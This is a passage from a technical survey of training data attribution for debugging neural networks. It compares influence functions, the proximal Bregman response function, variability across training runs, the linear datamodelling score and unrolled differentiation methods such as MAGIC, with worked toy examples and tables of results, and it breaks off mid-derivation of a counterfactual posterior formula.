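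They also object to rank correlation as a measure. In one of their examples, two networks both score about 0.85, although the estimated changes match the true ones in only one of them. Rank correlation ignores the sizes of the effects, which makes the other network's score too high. The objection therefore can't explain the low correlations in deep networks.

Their objection to the retraining procedure is stronger. During the further training, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but fluctuated on MNIST, which suggests that the MNIST model had left the minimum where Epifano and colleagues calculated its influence scores. The effect of removing one example also shrinks as datasets grow, while random differences between training runs need not. Removing an example changes the weights in the loss by 1/150 on Iris and 1/60,000 on MNIST.

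When Epifano and colleagues tried larger networks, only a small fully connected one on MNIST had a significant correlation, which agrees with Basu and colleagues' results. They conclude that a flawed test gives no evidence that the scores are uninformative, but such a test also gives no evidence that the scores are accurate. They acknowledge that they could not find where the procedure fails.

### Five gaps between retraining and the estimate

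Bae and colleagues started from full retraining and changed it step by step until it matched the influence function calculation. These steps divide the total difference between the two into five parts.

The first change is where retraining begins. *Cold-start* retraining begins from the original random parameters, and *warm-start* retraining begins from the trained ones. If the loss is shaped like a bowl, both reach the same minimum. If it is shaped like a long valley with a flat floor, each stops at a point on the floor near where it began. The difference between the two end points is the *warm-start gap*.

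A model with two parameters shows how much this can matter for debugging. It predicts $\theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2$, and training starts with both parameters at zero. Example A has input $(1,1)$ and target 2, and example B has input $(1,0)$ and target 2. Training ends at $(2,0)$, which fits both. Suppose B's target should have been 1, so the model wrongly predicts 2 for a test input of $(1,0)$. Without B, any two parameters that add up to 2 fit the data. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ then ends at $(1,1)$, which predicts 1 and corrects the error. A warm start from $(2,0)$ doesn't move, because the model already fits A, so the error remains. The influence function gives B a harm score of zero, because the model fits B perfectly and the gradient of B's loss is zero. This score matches the warm-start result but fails to identify B as the cause of the error.

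The *proximity gap* comes from damping, which acts like a spring that pulls the parameters back toward their trained values.

The *non-convergence gap* appears when training stops before reaching a minimum. Further training without an example then mostly continues the changes that would have happened anyway. In the model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose that training stopped at 5 instead of reaching the mean, 4. Further training without the 10 moves the parameter to 2, a change of −3. A third of that change, from 5 to 4, would have happened even with the 10 included. Basu and colleagues' ImageNet model had the same problem.

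*Linearisation error* comes from going straight on where the true path bends, and *solver error* from stopping LiSSA or conjugate gradients early.

Bae and colleagues measured the five parts by removing 20 randomly chosen examples from each dataset, one at a time. They computed each part as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data. Output scales differ between tasks, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

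| Model and data | Warm-start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, medical records | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Small network, strength of concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Small network, images of clothing | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder (reconstructs its input), MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
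| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer language model, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps make up nearly all of the mismatch, though the proximity gap is small in some of the smaller networks. The language model, which Bae and colleagues trained for only ten passes, has the largest non-convergence gap and is the only model in the table with a substantial linearisation error. Basu and colleagues retrained from the trained parameters, so the warm-start gap cannot explain their low correlations. The most likely explanations are damping, unfinished training and noise.

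Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a small network on MNIST. More weight decay reduced every part of the mismatch, longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and greater width reduced the linearisation error. Like Epifano and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap.

### The proximal Bregman response function

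Bae and colleagues reserve the word "error" for linearisation and the solver. In their view, the three larger gaps separate answers to different questions, and influence functions give an accurate answer to a question that few people had meant to ask. They define that question with the *proximal Bregman response function* (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training converged, and let $f(\theta,x_i)$ be the network's output on example $i$. The PBRF is

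$$\arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2,$$

with $\varepsilon = 1/n$ for a full removal.

The first term penalises changes to the model's predictions on the training data. Writing $\ell_i(y)$ for the loss on example $i$ when the output is $y$, the *Bregman divergence* $D_i$ is the amount by which the loss at a new output exceeds a straight-line forecast from the old output $y^s$:

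$$D_i(y,y^s) = \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y^s) - \nabla \ell_i(y^s)^\top (y-y^s).$$

If the loss is half the squared error, this simplifies to $\frac{1}{2}(y-y^s)^2$. The term no longer depends on the correct answer, so it penalizes any change from the current prediction, even an improvement. For the usual classification loss, it has the same effect as replacing the training labels with the model's own predicted probabilities.

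The second term, $-\varepsilon L(z,\theta)$, rewards the model for fitting $z$ worse. The third penalizes moving the parameters, and the damping $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty. The PBRF gives the parameters that result from pushing the model to fit $z$ worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters as close as possible to what they were.

The first and third terms both reach their minimum, zero, at $\theta^s$, so the trained model is a valid starting point even if training stopped early. The divergence also has zero slope there, so the curvature of the network itself contributes nothing to the Hessian, which equals the damped Gauss-Newton matrix $G+\lambda I$. An influence function computed with that matrix is therefore the exact first derivative of the PBRF, as *Steering by Influence* (2026) also emphasises. In the four-number model that stopped at 5, the undamped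 PBRF is 3.33 and the influence function estimates 3.75, while further training without the 10 leads to 2.

Bae and colleagues tested the claim by comparing influence estimates of test loss on MNIST with the results of the PBRF, warm-start retraining and cold-start retraining. The rank correlations were 0.99, 0.35 and 0.01 respectively for a fully connected network, and 0.76, 0.09 and −0.06 for ResNet-20. LeNet had the weakest correlation with the PBRF, at 0.52. With only 20 removals per network, the smaller correlations are hard to distinguish from zero. The removed examples were also chosen at random, which is a harder test than removing influential ones, as Basu and colleagues did.

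The PBRF has since become a common standard for judging influence calculations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* uses this restricted form of retraining to test EK-FAC on language models. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) also compares its estimates with the PBRF instead of with retraining on the original objective.

### Does the PBRF help to trace a failure?

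I think the PBRF is the wrong quantity for finding which data made a model go wrong. It preserves the model's current predictions, including those it learned from the suspect example. In the two-parameter model, the PBRF without B stays at $(2,0)$, so B appears harmless even though its wrong target is the only reason for the error. Close agreement with the PBRF shows that the influence calculation is accurate, which is useful when comparing solvers, but it doesn't show that the model would have avoided the failure without the example.

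The problem also occurs outside two-parameter models. *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* (2026) shows that an example's influence shrinks along with the model's remaining error on it, even when changing the example's label would still change the prediction. If a network has memorised a wrong label with near certainty, that example therefore has almost no influence. This makes debugging harder, because the usual response to a wrong label is to correct it, and the correction can still change the prediction.

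Bae and colleagues reply that many uses of influence functions don't depend on matching retraining. They gave random labels to 10% of a set of MNIST images and ranked each image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% by PBRF score contained over 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. This is compatible with the result on memorised labels, because scores can all shrink and still keep the same order. But the experiment only compared the scores with random inspection and did not use a failure set.

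The PBRF is closer to what someone needs when repairing an existing model with small changes, since a good repair should leave most predictions unchanged. However, *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution* objects that the PBRF's designers tailored its objective to resemble influence functions. Influence functions predict the results of ordinary further training, a more neutral standard, less well.

### Why influence fades with training

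*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examined five assumptions behind influence methods and concluded that only one seriously limits them.

One assumption behind influence functions is that the loss is convex, but an invertible Hessian has been proven to be enough. If the gradient is zero at the trained model's parameters, a slightly altered loss also has a zero-gradient point nearby, and the usual influence formula estimates its location. The proof does not guarantee that retraining would reach that point.

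Another assumption is that the Hessian can be inverted without numerical trouble. In their ResNet, the most negative curvature was about −5, and a damping of around 0.0001 is far too small to offset that. They recommend keeping only the directions with the largest curvatures in absolute value. This had helped earlier researchers find mislabelled examples, but Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against discarding the flat directions.

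The next two assumptions concern the path of training. Influence functions use only the finished model and ignore the path. A method called TracIn does follow it, by adding up products of training and test gradients at saved stages, but it assumes that each step's contribution is separate. In fact, a change at one step alters every later step. Suppose that the weight of $z$ falls by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and let $d_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change with $\varepsilon$. Then for ordinary gradient descent

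$$d_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\,d_t + \eta_t g_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ the Hessian at that step and $g_t$ the gradient of $z$'s loss. TracIn leaves out the term $-\eta_t H_t d_t$, which carries the effect of earlier steps forward.

This equation connects several methods. After one step from $d_0=0$, the change is $\eta_0 g_0$, so the effect on a test example is a product of gradients. If the gradient and curvature stay constant, the curvature is positive, and the learning rate is small enough, $d_t$ converges to $H^{-1}g$, the ordinary influence function. With negative curvature, $d_t$ grows instead. At a curvature of −5 and a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the earlier change by 1.05, so a hundred steps multiply it by about 131.

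Such growth undermines the fifth assumption, that a small change to the loss causes a proportionally small change to the final parameters. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper limit on the distance between the original and altered runs, and this limit rises exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. The limit doesn't show that the runs separate, but when they gave extra weight to 16 training examples, the parameters of a ResNet and of BERT, a pretrained language model, each diverged roughly exponentially from those of the original run. Both runs used the same data order, so shuffling did not cause the divergence.

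To see how divergence affects the scores, Schioppa and colleagues reduced the weight of 32 training examples one at a time and tracked the loss on 16 test examples as training continued. For BERT, the scores predicted the changes in loss well after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation started lower and also declined. They conclude that influence scores can predict changes in loss over only a limited amount of further training.

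*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution* reports a somewhat different pattern, after averaging 100 runs of further training for each of 50 to 100 removed examples. Products of gradients predicted the results well at first, but less well as training continued. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA were steadier and sometimes improved, but never matched the best early scores of gradient products. The equation for $d_t$ helps explain this, because curvature has little effect in the first steps and more later. All the methods did much worse on images and text than on tabular data.

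### Correcting errors with a few steps

If influence scores are reliable only over short stretches of training, they should be useful for correcting a model's errors with a few training steps. For individual wrong predictions, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported each one. They relabelled these examples with the test example's correct label and trained for at most 50 steps with extra weight on them. In a second version, they kept the labels and trained on the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction. For comparison, they relabelled random training examples that shared the predicted label.

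Both versions corrected many more of BERT's errors than the random choice did in classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the influential images raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps. Training on the opposing images didn't work well there, since only 54% of them had the label needed for the correction.

These results show that changing influential examples can be an effective way to change a prediction, but they don't show that the examples were at fault. Both datasets are largely clean, so relabelling mostly replaced correct labels with wrong ones. To check for side effects, Schioppa and colleagues counted how many predictions changed on 50 other test examples. They did not study whether the correction carried over to similar cases, which would be the main question for a failure set with a shared cause.

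### Following the whole training run

The most important revision since 2023 concerns the fifth assumption. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) differentiated through the entire training run to calculate the exact derivative of a model's output with respect to the weight of every training example. Their algorithm starts from the gradient of the output at the final parameters and works backward through the training steps, adding each step's contribution. It accounts for the path of training and doesn't require an inverse Hessian or a model trained to a minimum. They also fixed the initial parameters and the order of the data, so the prediction is for one particular model.

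They then removed random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than chance. A first-order estimate can therefore predict retraining very well if the derivative follows the actual training run. Much of the earlier failure must come from replacing that derivative with one calculated from the finished model. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) makes the related criticism that scores based only on the final model cannot reflect when in training an example had its effect.

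This does not refute Schioppa and colleagues' result on divergence. Ilyas and Engstrom's method requires *smooth* training, in which a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly, and many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there, but this misses the effects of the earlier data. The predictions also become less accurate as the share of data removed grows to 20%. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) finds that the validity of the scores depends on the training recipe, and that the quantity carried backward through the training steps can overflow over a full run. Exponential growth like that described by Schioppa and colleagues would cause such an overflow.

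The method also needs access to the training run, and each quantity it explains takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends it to many test examples at once. That extension is unnecessary for a single failure set, whose total loss is one number, so one backward pass gives a harm score for every training example. The exact derivative is therefore a better choice than an ordinary influence function if the model is small enough to train several times and the training is smooth.

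## Is the effect of one training example stable across training runs?

Each training run normally starts from new random parameters and processes the examples in a new order, so the trained model is one random draw from the models that the same data and procedure could have produced. A single leave-one-out comparison trains one model with the example and one without it, so the difference between them combines the example's effect with random variation between the runs.

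Random variation between training runs can easily be larger than the effect of removing one example. Suppose that removing one mislabelled image lowers the total loss on the forty misread 7s by 0.8 on average, while that loss varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 5.7, about seven times the effect. If the variation follows a bell curve, a single comparison will show the wrong sign 44% of the time. Averaging 200 runs with the image and 200 without it reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.4, which is still half the effect.

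Giving both runs the same initial parameters and data order removes some of the noise, but only while the runs stay close together. Schioppa and colleagues measured exponential divergence, which can soon drive the runs apart.

### How often does an effect stand out from the noise?

In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) treat the leave-one-out effect as a random variable. For each training example, they trained ten models with it and ten without it. They saved every model after each of the last five passes through the data, which gave 50 models of each kind. In some experiments the ten runs had different initial parameters, and in others they differed only in how training grouped the examples into batches.

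They then used a t-test to check whether the average effect differed from zero. The test compares the average with its standard error and gives a *p-value*, the probability of seeing an average at least that large if the true effect were zero. A low p-value means that the effect stands out from the noise. To test every pair of a training image and a test image, they kept the datasets small. One had 150 training images of three handwritten digits and 900 test images, which makes 135,000 pairs. The other had 500 training and 500 test images from CIFAR-10. These are some of the average p-values:

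| Model and training data | What varied between runs | Average p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer convolutional network, 150 digits | Batches | 0.025 |
| Two-layer convolutional network, 150 digits | Initial parameters | 0.331 |
| Two-layer convolutional network, 500 CIFAR-10 images | Initial parameters | 0.692 |
| Two-layer convolutional network, all 60,000 MNIST digits | Initial parameters | 0.761 |
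| Pretrained vision transformer, 150 digits | Batches | 0.786 |

When the training set had 150 digits and every run started from the same initial parameters, almost every training image had a consistent effect on almost every test image. Varying the initial parameters made most effects uncertain. Retraining on the full MNIST data took so much computation that Nguyen and colleagues tested only 1,000 pairs of training and test images. Every experiment with a convolutional network on the small datasets produced some pairs with a stable effect, but the vision transformer, a larger model in which they trained only a small added part, produced almost none.

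The p-values are approximate. If no example had any effect, an accurate test would give p-values that average 0.5. Several of these averages are higher, so the test probably overstates the noise, possibly because the models with and without an example shared their initial parameters, while the variance formula also compares models with different initial parameters.

A high p-value is also ambiguous, because the effect may change from run to run or the training image may have no real effect on that test image. Most training images have little to do with most test images, so a few strongly harmful examples could still cause a particular failure even if the share of stable pairs is low. The experiments did not use failure sets, so they do not show how often such examples have stable effects.

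In the experiment closest to debugging, Nguyen and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the training images and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The share of wrong labels near the top of the list varied widely from one trained model to another. A ranking from a single model may therefore be unusually good or bad by chance, so averaging the scores over several models is a sensible precaution.

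The estimates were about as unstable as the effects they were meant to predict. Influence functions had average p-values of 0.352 on the digits and 0.575 on CIFAR-10 when the initial parameters varied. Their averages over the 50 models did not correlate with the average effects of retraining, but did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on the example. The cosine of the angle between the training and test gradients was a far more stable score, with an average p-value of 0.003 on the digits. However, the true effects on the digits were not stable, so the score's consistency does not show that it is accurate.

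Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting attribution only when a training example's effect on a test example is consistent across runs. In those cases, the estimates correlated somewhat better with the results of retraining, but still weakly.

### Mean, variance and Wasserstein influence

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that the variation between runs belongs in the definition of influence. Let $X$ be the loss on the failure set after training on all the data, and let $Y$ be the loss after training without the example $z$. Both are random, and one can compare their distributions in several ways:

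- *Mean influence* is $\mathbb{E}(X) - \mathbb{E}(Y)$, the average fall in the loss when $z$ is absent. This is the average harm of $z$.
- *Variance influence* is $\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{Var}(X)$, the increase in the spread of the results when $z$ is absent.
- *Wasserstein influence* is a distance between the two distributions. For a single number such as a loss, sort the results of each kind from lowest to highest, pair them in that order, and take the root mean square of the gaps.

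Suppose four runs with $z$ give losses of 58, 60, 60 and 62, and four runs without it give 50, 60, 60 and 70. Both averages are 60, so the mean influence is zero, but removing $z$ makes the loss much less predictable. The variance rises from 2 to 50, so the variance influence is 48, and the Wasserstein influence is 5.7.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they fitted a small network to points on a curve. Removing the thirtieth training point shifted the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing the thirty-first shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary widely between training runs, so this point had the highest Wasserstein influence.

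Larger experiments measured the effect of removing random groups of training examples, then compared the 10% of groups ranked highest under different measures of influence. Mean and Wasserstein influence shared 47% of these top groups for a network that predicts concrete strength and 54% for a network trained on MNIST. Mean and variance influence shared only 8% and 11%, respectively, about what chance would produce.

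For most failure sets, mean influence is the natural choice because the aim is to lower the loss. Variance influence is useful when an error appears in only some runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used it to pick out MNIST images whose removal was predicted to make results vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed the prediction. The Bayesian influence function, which is estimated from parameters sampled from a posterior, also measures a change in a mean.

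### Noisy, not broken

Low correlations between influence estimates and retraining results can result from noise. Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed single examples from the concrete dataset and predicted the effects by differentiating through the training run. The correlation was close to zero when they compared the predictions with individual retrained models, but approached 90% when they averaged both the predictions and the retraining results over hundreds of random seeds. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement did not depend on matching the runs. They conclude that leave-one-out retraining is noisy but not fundamentally flawed.

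This seems to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues, who averaged over 50 models and found no correlation. But those models came from only ten independent runs, which may be too few. Another difference is that Nguyen and colleagues tested estimates computed from finished models, whereas the 90% figure comes from a method that follows the whole training run, tested on a small network with eight inputs. Noise probably explains some of the weak correlations that Basu and colleagues found in deep image networks, but we can't tell from this experiment how much.

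### What the influence function converges to

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove two theorems that justify influence functions without assuming a convex loss. The first concerns $d_t$ from the previous section, the rate at which the parameters after $t$ training steps change as the weight of $z$ falls. Under the theorem's assumptions, as training continues,

$$d_t \;\longrightarrow\; H^{+} g \;+\; \text{a part in the flat directions},$$

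where $H$ is the Hessian at the minimum that this run reaches and $g$ is the gradient of $z$'s loss there. $H^{+}$ is the *pseudoinverse*, which inverts the curvature in every curved direction and ignores the flat ones. The first term is therefore the ordinary influence function. The second depends on the history of the run and need not settle down.

The theorem assumes that:

- the learning rate shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that training does not stall before it reaches a minimum;
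- the gradient of $z$'s loss and the curvature of the training loss are bounded and change smoothly;
- the parameters and $d_t$ both stay bounded;
- training ends at a local minimum and not at a saddle point, and approaches it fast enough;
- at the minimum, every direction is either exactly flat or has at least some fixed amount of curvature, and $g$ has no part in the flat directions.

These conditions allow many minima. Each training run reaches its own minimum, and the influence function describes how that minimum moves when $z$ is removed. One can therefore train several models, shift each model's parameters by $\frac{1}{n}H^{+}g$, and treat the results as approximate samples of the models that training without $z$ would produce.

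The assumption that $d_t$ stays bounded is strong because it excludes the exponential growth that Schioppa and colleagues measured. Convergence can also be very slow. In a direction with curvature $a$ and a constant learning rate $\eta$, $d_t$ takes on the order of $1/(\eta a)$ steps to settle, which is a million steps when $\eta = 0.01$ and $a = 0.0001$.

On the concrete data, the changes predicted by influence functions correlated about 90% with those predicted by differentiating through training late in training, and smaller learning rates gave better agreement. The flat directions hardly affected the network's predictions, so leaving them out did little harm. This 90% is the correlation between the two estimates and is separate from the 90% agreement with retraining.

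The second theorem replaces the training run with a *Boltzmann distribution*, which gives each setting of the parameters a probability that falls exponentially with its loss:

$$p_\varepsilon(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big\{-\beta\,[\,J(\theta) - \varepsilon L(z,\theta)\,]\big\}.$$

Here $J$ is the average training loss, $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the weight of $z$ falls, and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates around the settings with the lowest loss.

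Suppose we want to turn samples from the original distribution, $p_0$, into samples from $p_\varepsilon$ by adding a small shift $\varepsilon\, r(\theta)$ to each. We choose $r$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the shifted samples' distribution and $p_\varepsilon$ for small enough $\varepsilon$. In the limit of low temperature, the best $r$ at the minima is the influence function, $H^{+}g$.

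This result assumes that the loss attains its minimum, that its first three derivatives are bounded, and that the nonzero curvatures at the minima stay above some positive constant. All parameter settings with the lowest training loss must also fit $z$ equally well. Ordinary training does not sample from a Boltzmann distribution, although stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a noisy version of gradient descent, does in the limit.

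Both theorems describe an infinitesimal change in the weight of $z$, and removing $z$ entirely can have a very different effect. In the two-parameter model from the previous section, example B has a wrong target and causes the error. Training to convergence ends at $(2,0)$ as long as B has any positive weight. The end point jumps to $(1,1)$, which corrects the error, only when the weight is exactly zero. The derivative at full weight is zero, so B seems harmless even when a method follows the whole training run.

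### The linear datamodelling score

Since removing one example gives such a weak signal, most recent tests remove many at once. The *linear datamodelling score* (LDS) works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data to remove, all of the same size.
2. Retrain without each subset and record the loss on a test example. If the random seed varies, average over several runs.
3. Predict each change in loss by adding up the estimated effects of the removed examples.
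4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, and average it over the test examples.

The model of the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how this works. The failure is a test value of 2, and the influence function estimates that removing 10, 3, 2 or 1 would change its loss by −3, +0.5, +1 or +1.5. There are six ways to remove two of the four numbers:

| Values removed | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
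|---|---|---|
| 3 and 10 | −2.5 | −1.88 |
| 2 and 10 | −2 | −2 |
| 1 and 10 | −1.5 | −1.88 |
| 2 and 3 | +1.5 | +4.13 |
| 1 and 3 | +2 | +6 |
| 1 and 2 | +2.5 | +8.13 |

The two orders are nearly the same, and the LDS is 0.90. But the predicted change for removing 1 and 2 is less than a third of the true one. Multiplying every prediction by a thousand would leave the LDS at 0.90, because the LDS depends only on the order of the predictions, not their size. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that approximations such as K-FAC often get the size of the effect wrong by a large factor even when the correlation is good.

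The LDS also cannot show which examples are harmful and which are helpful. Adding 5 to each of the four estimates would make them all positive, and no number, not even 10, would appear harmful. Every prediction in the table would rise by 10, so their order, and therefore the LDS, would stay the same. Someone who wants to delete only the examples with positive harm scores needs a separate test of whether the zero point is correct.

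A third gap is the spread of results between runs. When results are averaged over seeds, the LDS tests how well a method ranks groups by mean influence, so Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that use variance or Wasserstein influence instead. They tested these on 20 random subsets, each missing 10% of the data, with 50 training runs per subset. Only differentiating through training predicted the changes in variance with any success. The Wasserstein version also showed differences between methods that the ordinary LDS did not, such as the difference between using the full Hessian and using one that leaves out the links between layers.

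Linear datamodeling scores (LDS) from different papers are hard to compare because some researchers remove 1% of the data and others remove half, and linear predictions usually become less accurate as more is removed. When researchers train only one model per subset, with a new seed each time, noise can give even a perfect prediction of the average effect a low LDS.

### Following the training run

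Differentiating through every step of training, also called *unrolling*, takes a lot of computing resources. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that needs fewer. It divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as statistically unchanging within each segment. It therefore needs only a few saved models, six in the paper's experiments, instead of one for every step.

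A simplified version shows why this helps. If $H$ and $g$ stay constant for $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the effect of those steps has a closed form:

$$d_K = (I-\eta H)^K d_0 + \big[I-(I-\eta H)^K\big]H^{-1}g.$$

The first term carries earlier effects forward, and the second adds the effect of the current segment. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $K = 1{,}000$, the second term multiplies the gradient by about 1 in a direction with curvature 1, as an influence function would. In a direction with curvature 0.0001, it multiplies the gradient by about 10, whereas the undamped influence function multiplies it by 10,000. A thousand steps are too few for the parameters to move that far. The length of training therefore has much the same effect as damping of $1/(\eta K) = 0.1$, but the training run determines the amount, not a rule of thumb. Because the method works by segments, it can also attribute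 an effect to a particular stage of training.

MAGIC, the exact method of Ilyas and Engstrom, uses the REPLAY algorithm for its backward pass. A simple backward pass would have to save the model after every training step. *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to training data for robots, explains that REPLAY saves only some of the models and rebuilds the others by rerunning the updates from the most recent saved one. The number of models in memory then grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

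MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single GPU for one CIFAR-10 test image, while EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. EK-FAC is faster when there are many separate queries, because its total compute time stays roughly constant while MAGIC's grows with each query. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss, which the LDS does not test.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* measured MAGIC's accuracy again, using 300 retrained models for each share of data removed. On CIFAR-10, the LDS averaged over ten seeds was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, the LDS was above 0.99 in both cases. Fine-tuning from a fixed pretrained model seems easier to predict than training from scratch.

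Scoring the training examples separately for each failure takes much more compute than scoring them once for the failures' total loss. The same paper tried to recover the scores for 500 CIFAR-10 test images from fewer than 500 passes. With 1% of the training examples removed, its best method reached an LDS of only 0.34 using 50 passes and 0.45 using 100.

### What changes when the randomness is fixed

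Ilyas and Engstrom call their task *single-model* attribution, because with a fixed seed the same data always produce the same model. To see what this changes, let $f$ be the loss after retraining on some altered dataset, and let $\hat f$ be a method's prediction. When the seed varies, the expected squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

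A better method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the seed removes the second part and makes near-perfect prediction possible, which helps explain why MAGIC's scores can be so high.

With a fixed seed, the scores show which examples made this particular model fail, and some of those examples might be harmless in another run. Such scores are suited to investigating one model's behaviour. They are less useful to someone who plans to delete the harmful examples and retrain with a new seed, because that person needs the average effect over seeds.

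Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging the scores from several runs gives the average effect. Computing the scores for each run takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training, so ten seeds take as much as 30 to 50 training runs. In the example of the forty misread 7s, measuring the effect of a single image took 400 runs, while the ten seeds give an estimate for every training image. The safest examples to act on are those with a positive harm score in all ten seeds.

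If the failing model already exists and its training procedure was not smooth enough for MAGIC, one has to train a smoother variant and analyse that instead. The scores then describe the variant rather than the original model.

### Where methods that follow training go wrong

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines the errors of methods in this family that need less compute. It defines an example's true effect narrowly, as the change in the final loss when the example is left out of one particular update and everything else in the run stays the same. It divides the errors into those caused by describing the training procedure wrongly, by approximations in the method, and by the hardware, such as rounding. The hardware errors were relatively small.

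The largest error of description concerned the optimiser. Most methods assume plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but most modern models train with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each parameter. An example therefore affects later updates through these averages as well as through the parameters. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the estimate that accounts for this. These are the rank correlations with the true effects:

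| Model | Learning rate | Estimate assuming SGD | Estimate following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

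Matching the optimiser helped in every case, but the learning rate mattered at least as much for the convolutional network and Llama. Most of the remaining error came from treating each update as linear. A higher learning rate makes each step longer, which increases the error per step, and these errors add up over later steps. On MNIST, estimates for examples used near the end of training were almost perfect at every learning rate tested, while estimates for early examples were much worse. An example that did its damage early in a long run is therefore hard to find with these methods.

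MAGIC differentiates the updates of whichever optimiser the model used, so it avoids the optimiser mismatch. It still extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change, but Deng and colleagues did not analyse MAGIC, and their largest model had about a billion parameters. Their correlations are not comparable with MAGIC's LDS, because their experiments removed one example from one update, while the LDS tests remove hundreds of examples from the whole run.

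They also derived a formula that estimates the size of the error for each training example without retraining. On MNIST, its rank correlation with the actual error was between 0.83 and 0.89. Someone debugging a model could use such a formula to identify which harm scores need checking by retraining before deleting data.

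## How does the counterfactual posterior rank training examples?

The influence estimates described so far begin with a trained model and work out how its parameters would shift without an example. Tanno and colleagues begin with the posterior, the distribution over all the parameter settings that the data support. For a group $C$ of suspect training examples, the *counterfactual posterior* $p(\theta \mid D\setminus C)$ is the posterior that would hold if $C$ had been absent. The group's responsibility is the amount by which this posterior predicts the failure set's correct answers better than the original posterior does:

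$$r(C) = \log p(F \mid D\setminus C) - \log p(F \mid D).$$

Here $p(F \mid D) = \int p(F \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$ is the probability of the correct answers, averaged over the posterior. A positive $r(C)$ means that removing $C$ would make the correct answers more probable, so $r(C)$ can be used as a harm score without changing its sign. If $r(C)$ is 0.69, removing $C$ would double the probability of the correct answers.

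Computing $r(C)$ directly requires a new posterior for every group. Rearranging it with Bayes' rule reduces this to one new posterior for all the groups.

### Deriving the formula

Assume that the examples are independent once the parameters are known, so that the likelihood of the training data is a product with one factor per example. Removing $C$ then divides the posterior by the likelihood of $C$:

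$$p(\theta \mid D\setminus C) = \frac{1}{Z_C}\,\frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(C \mid \theta)}, \qquad Z_C = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid D}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(C\mid\theta)}\right].$$

The constant $Z_C$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Parameter settings that fit $C$ badly become more probable, because $C$ no longer counts against them. Averaging the likelihood of the failure set over this distribution gives

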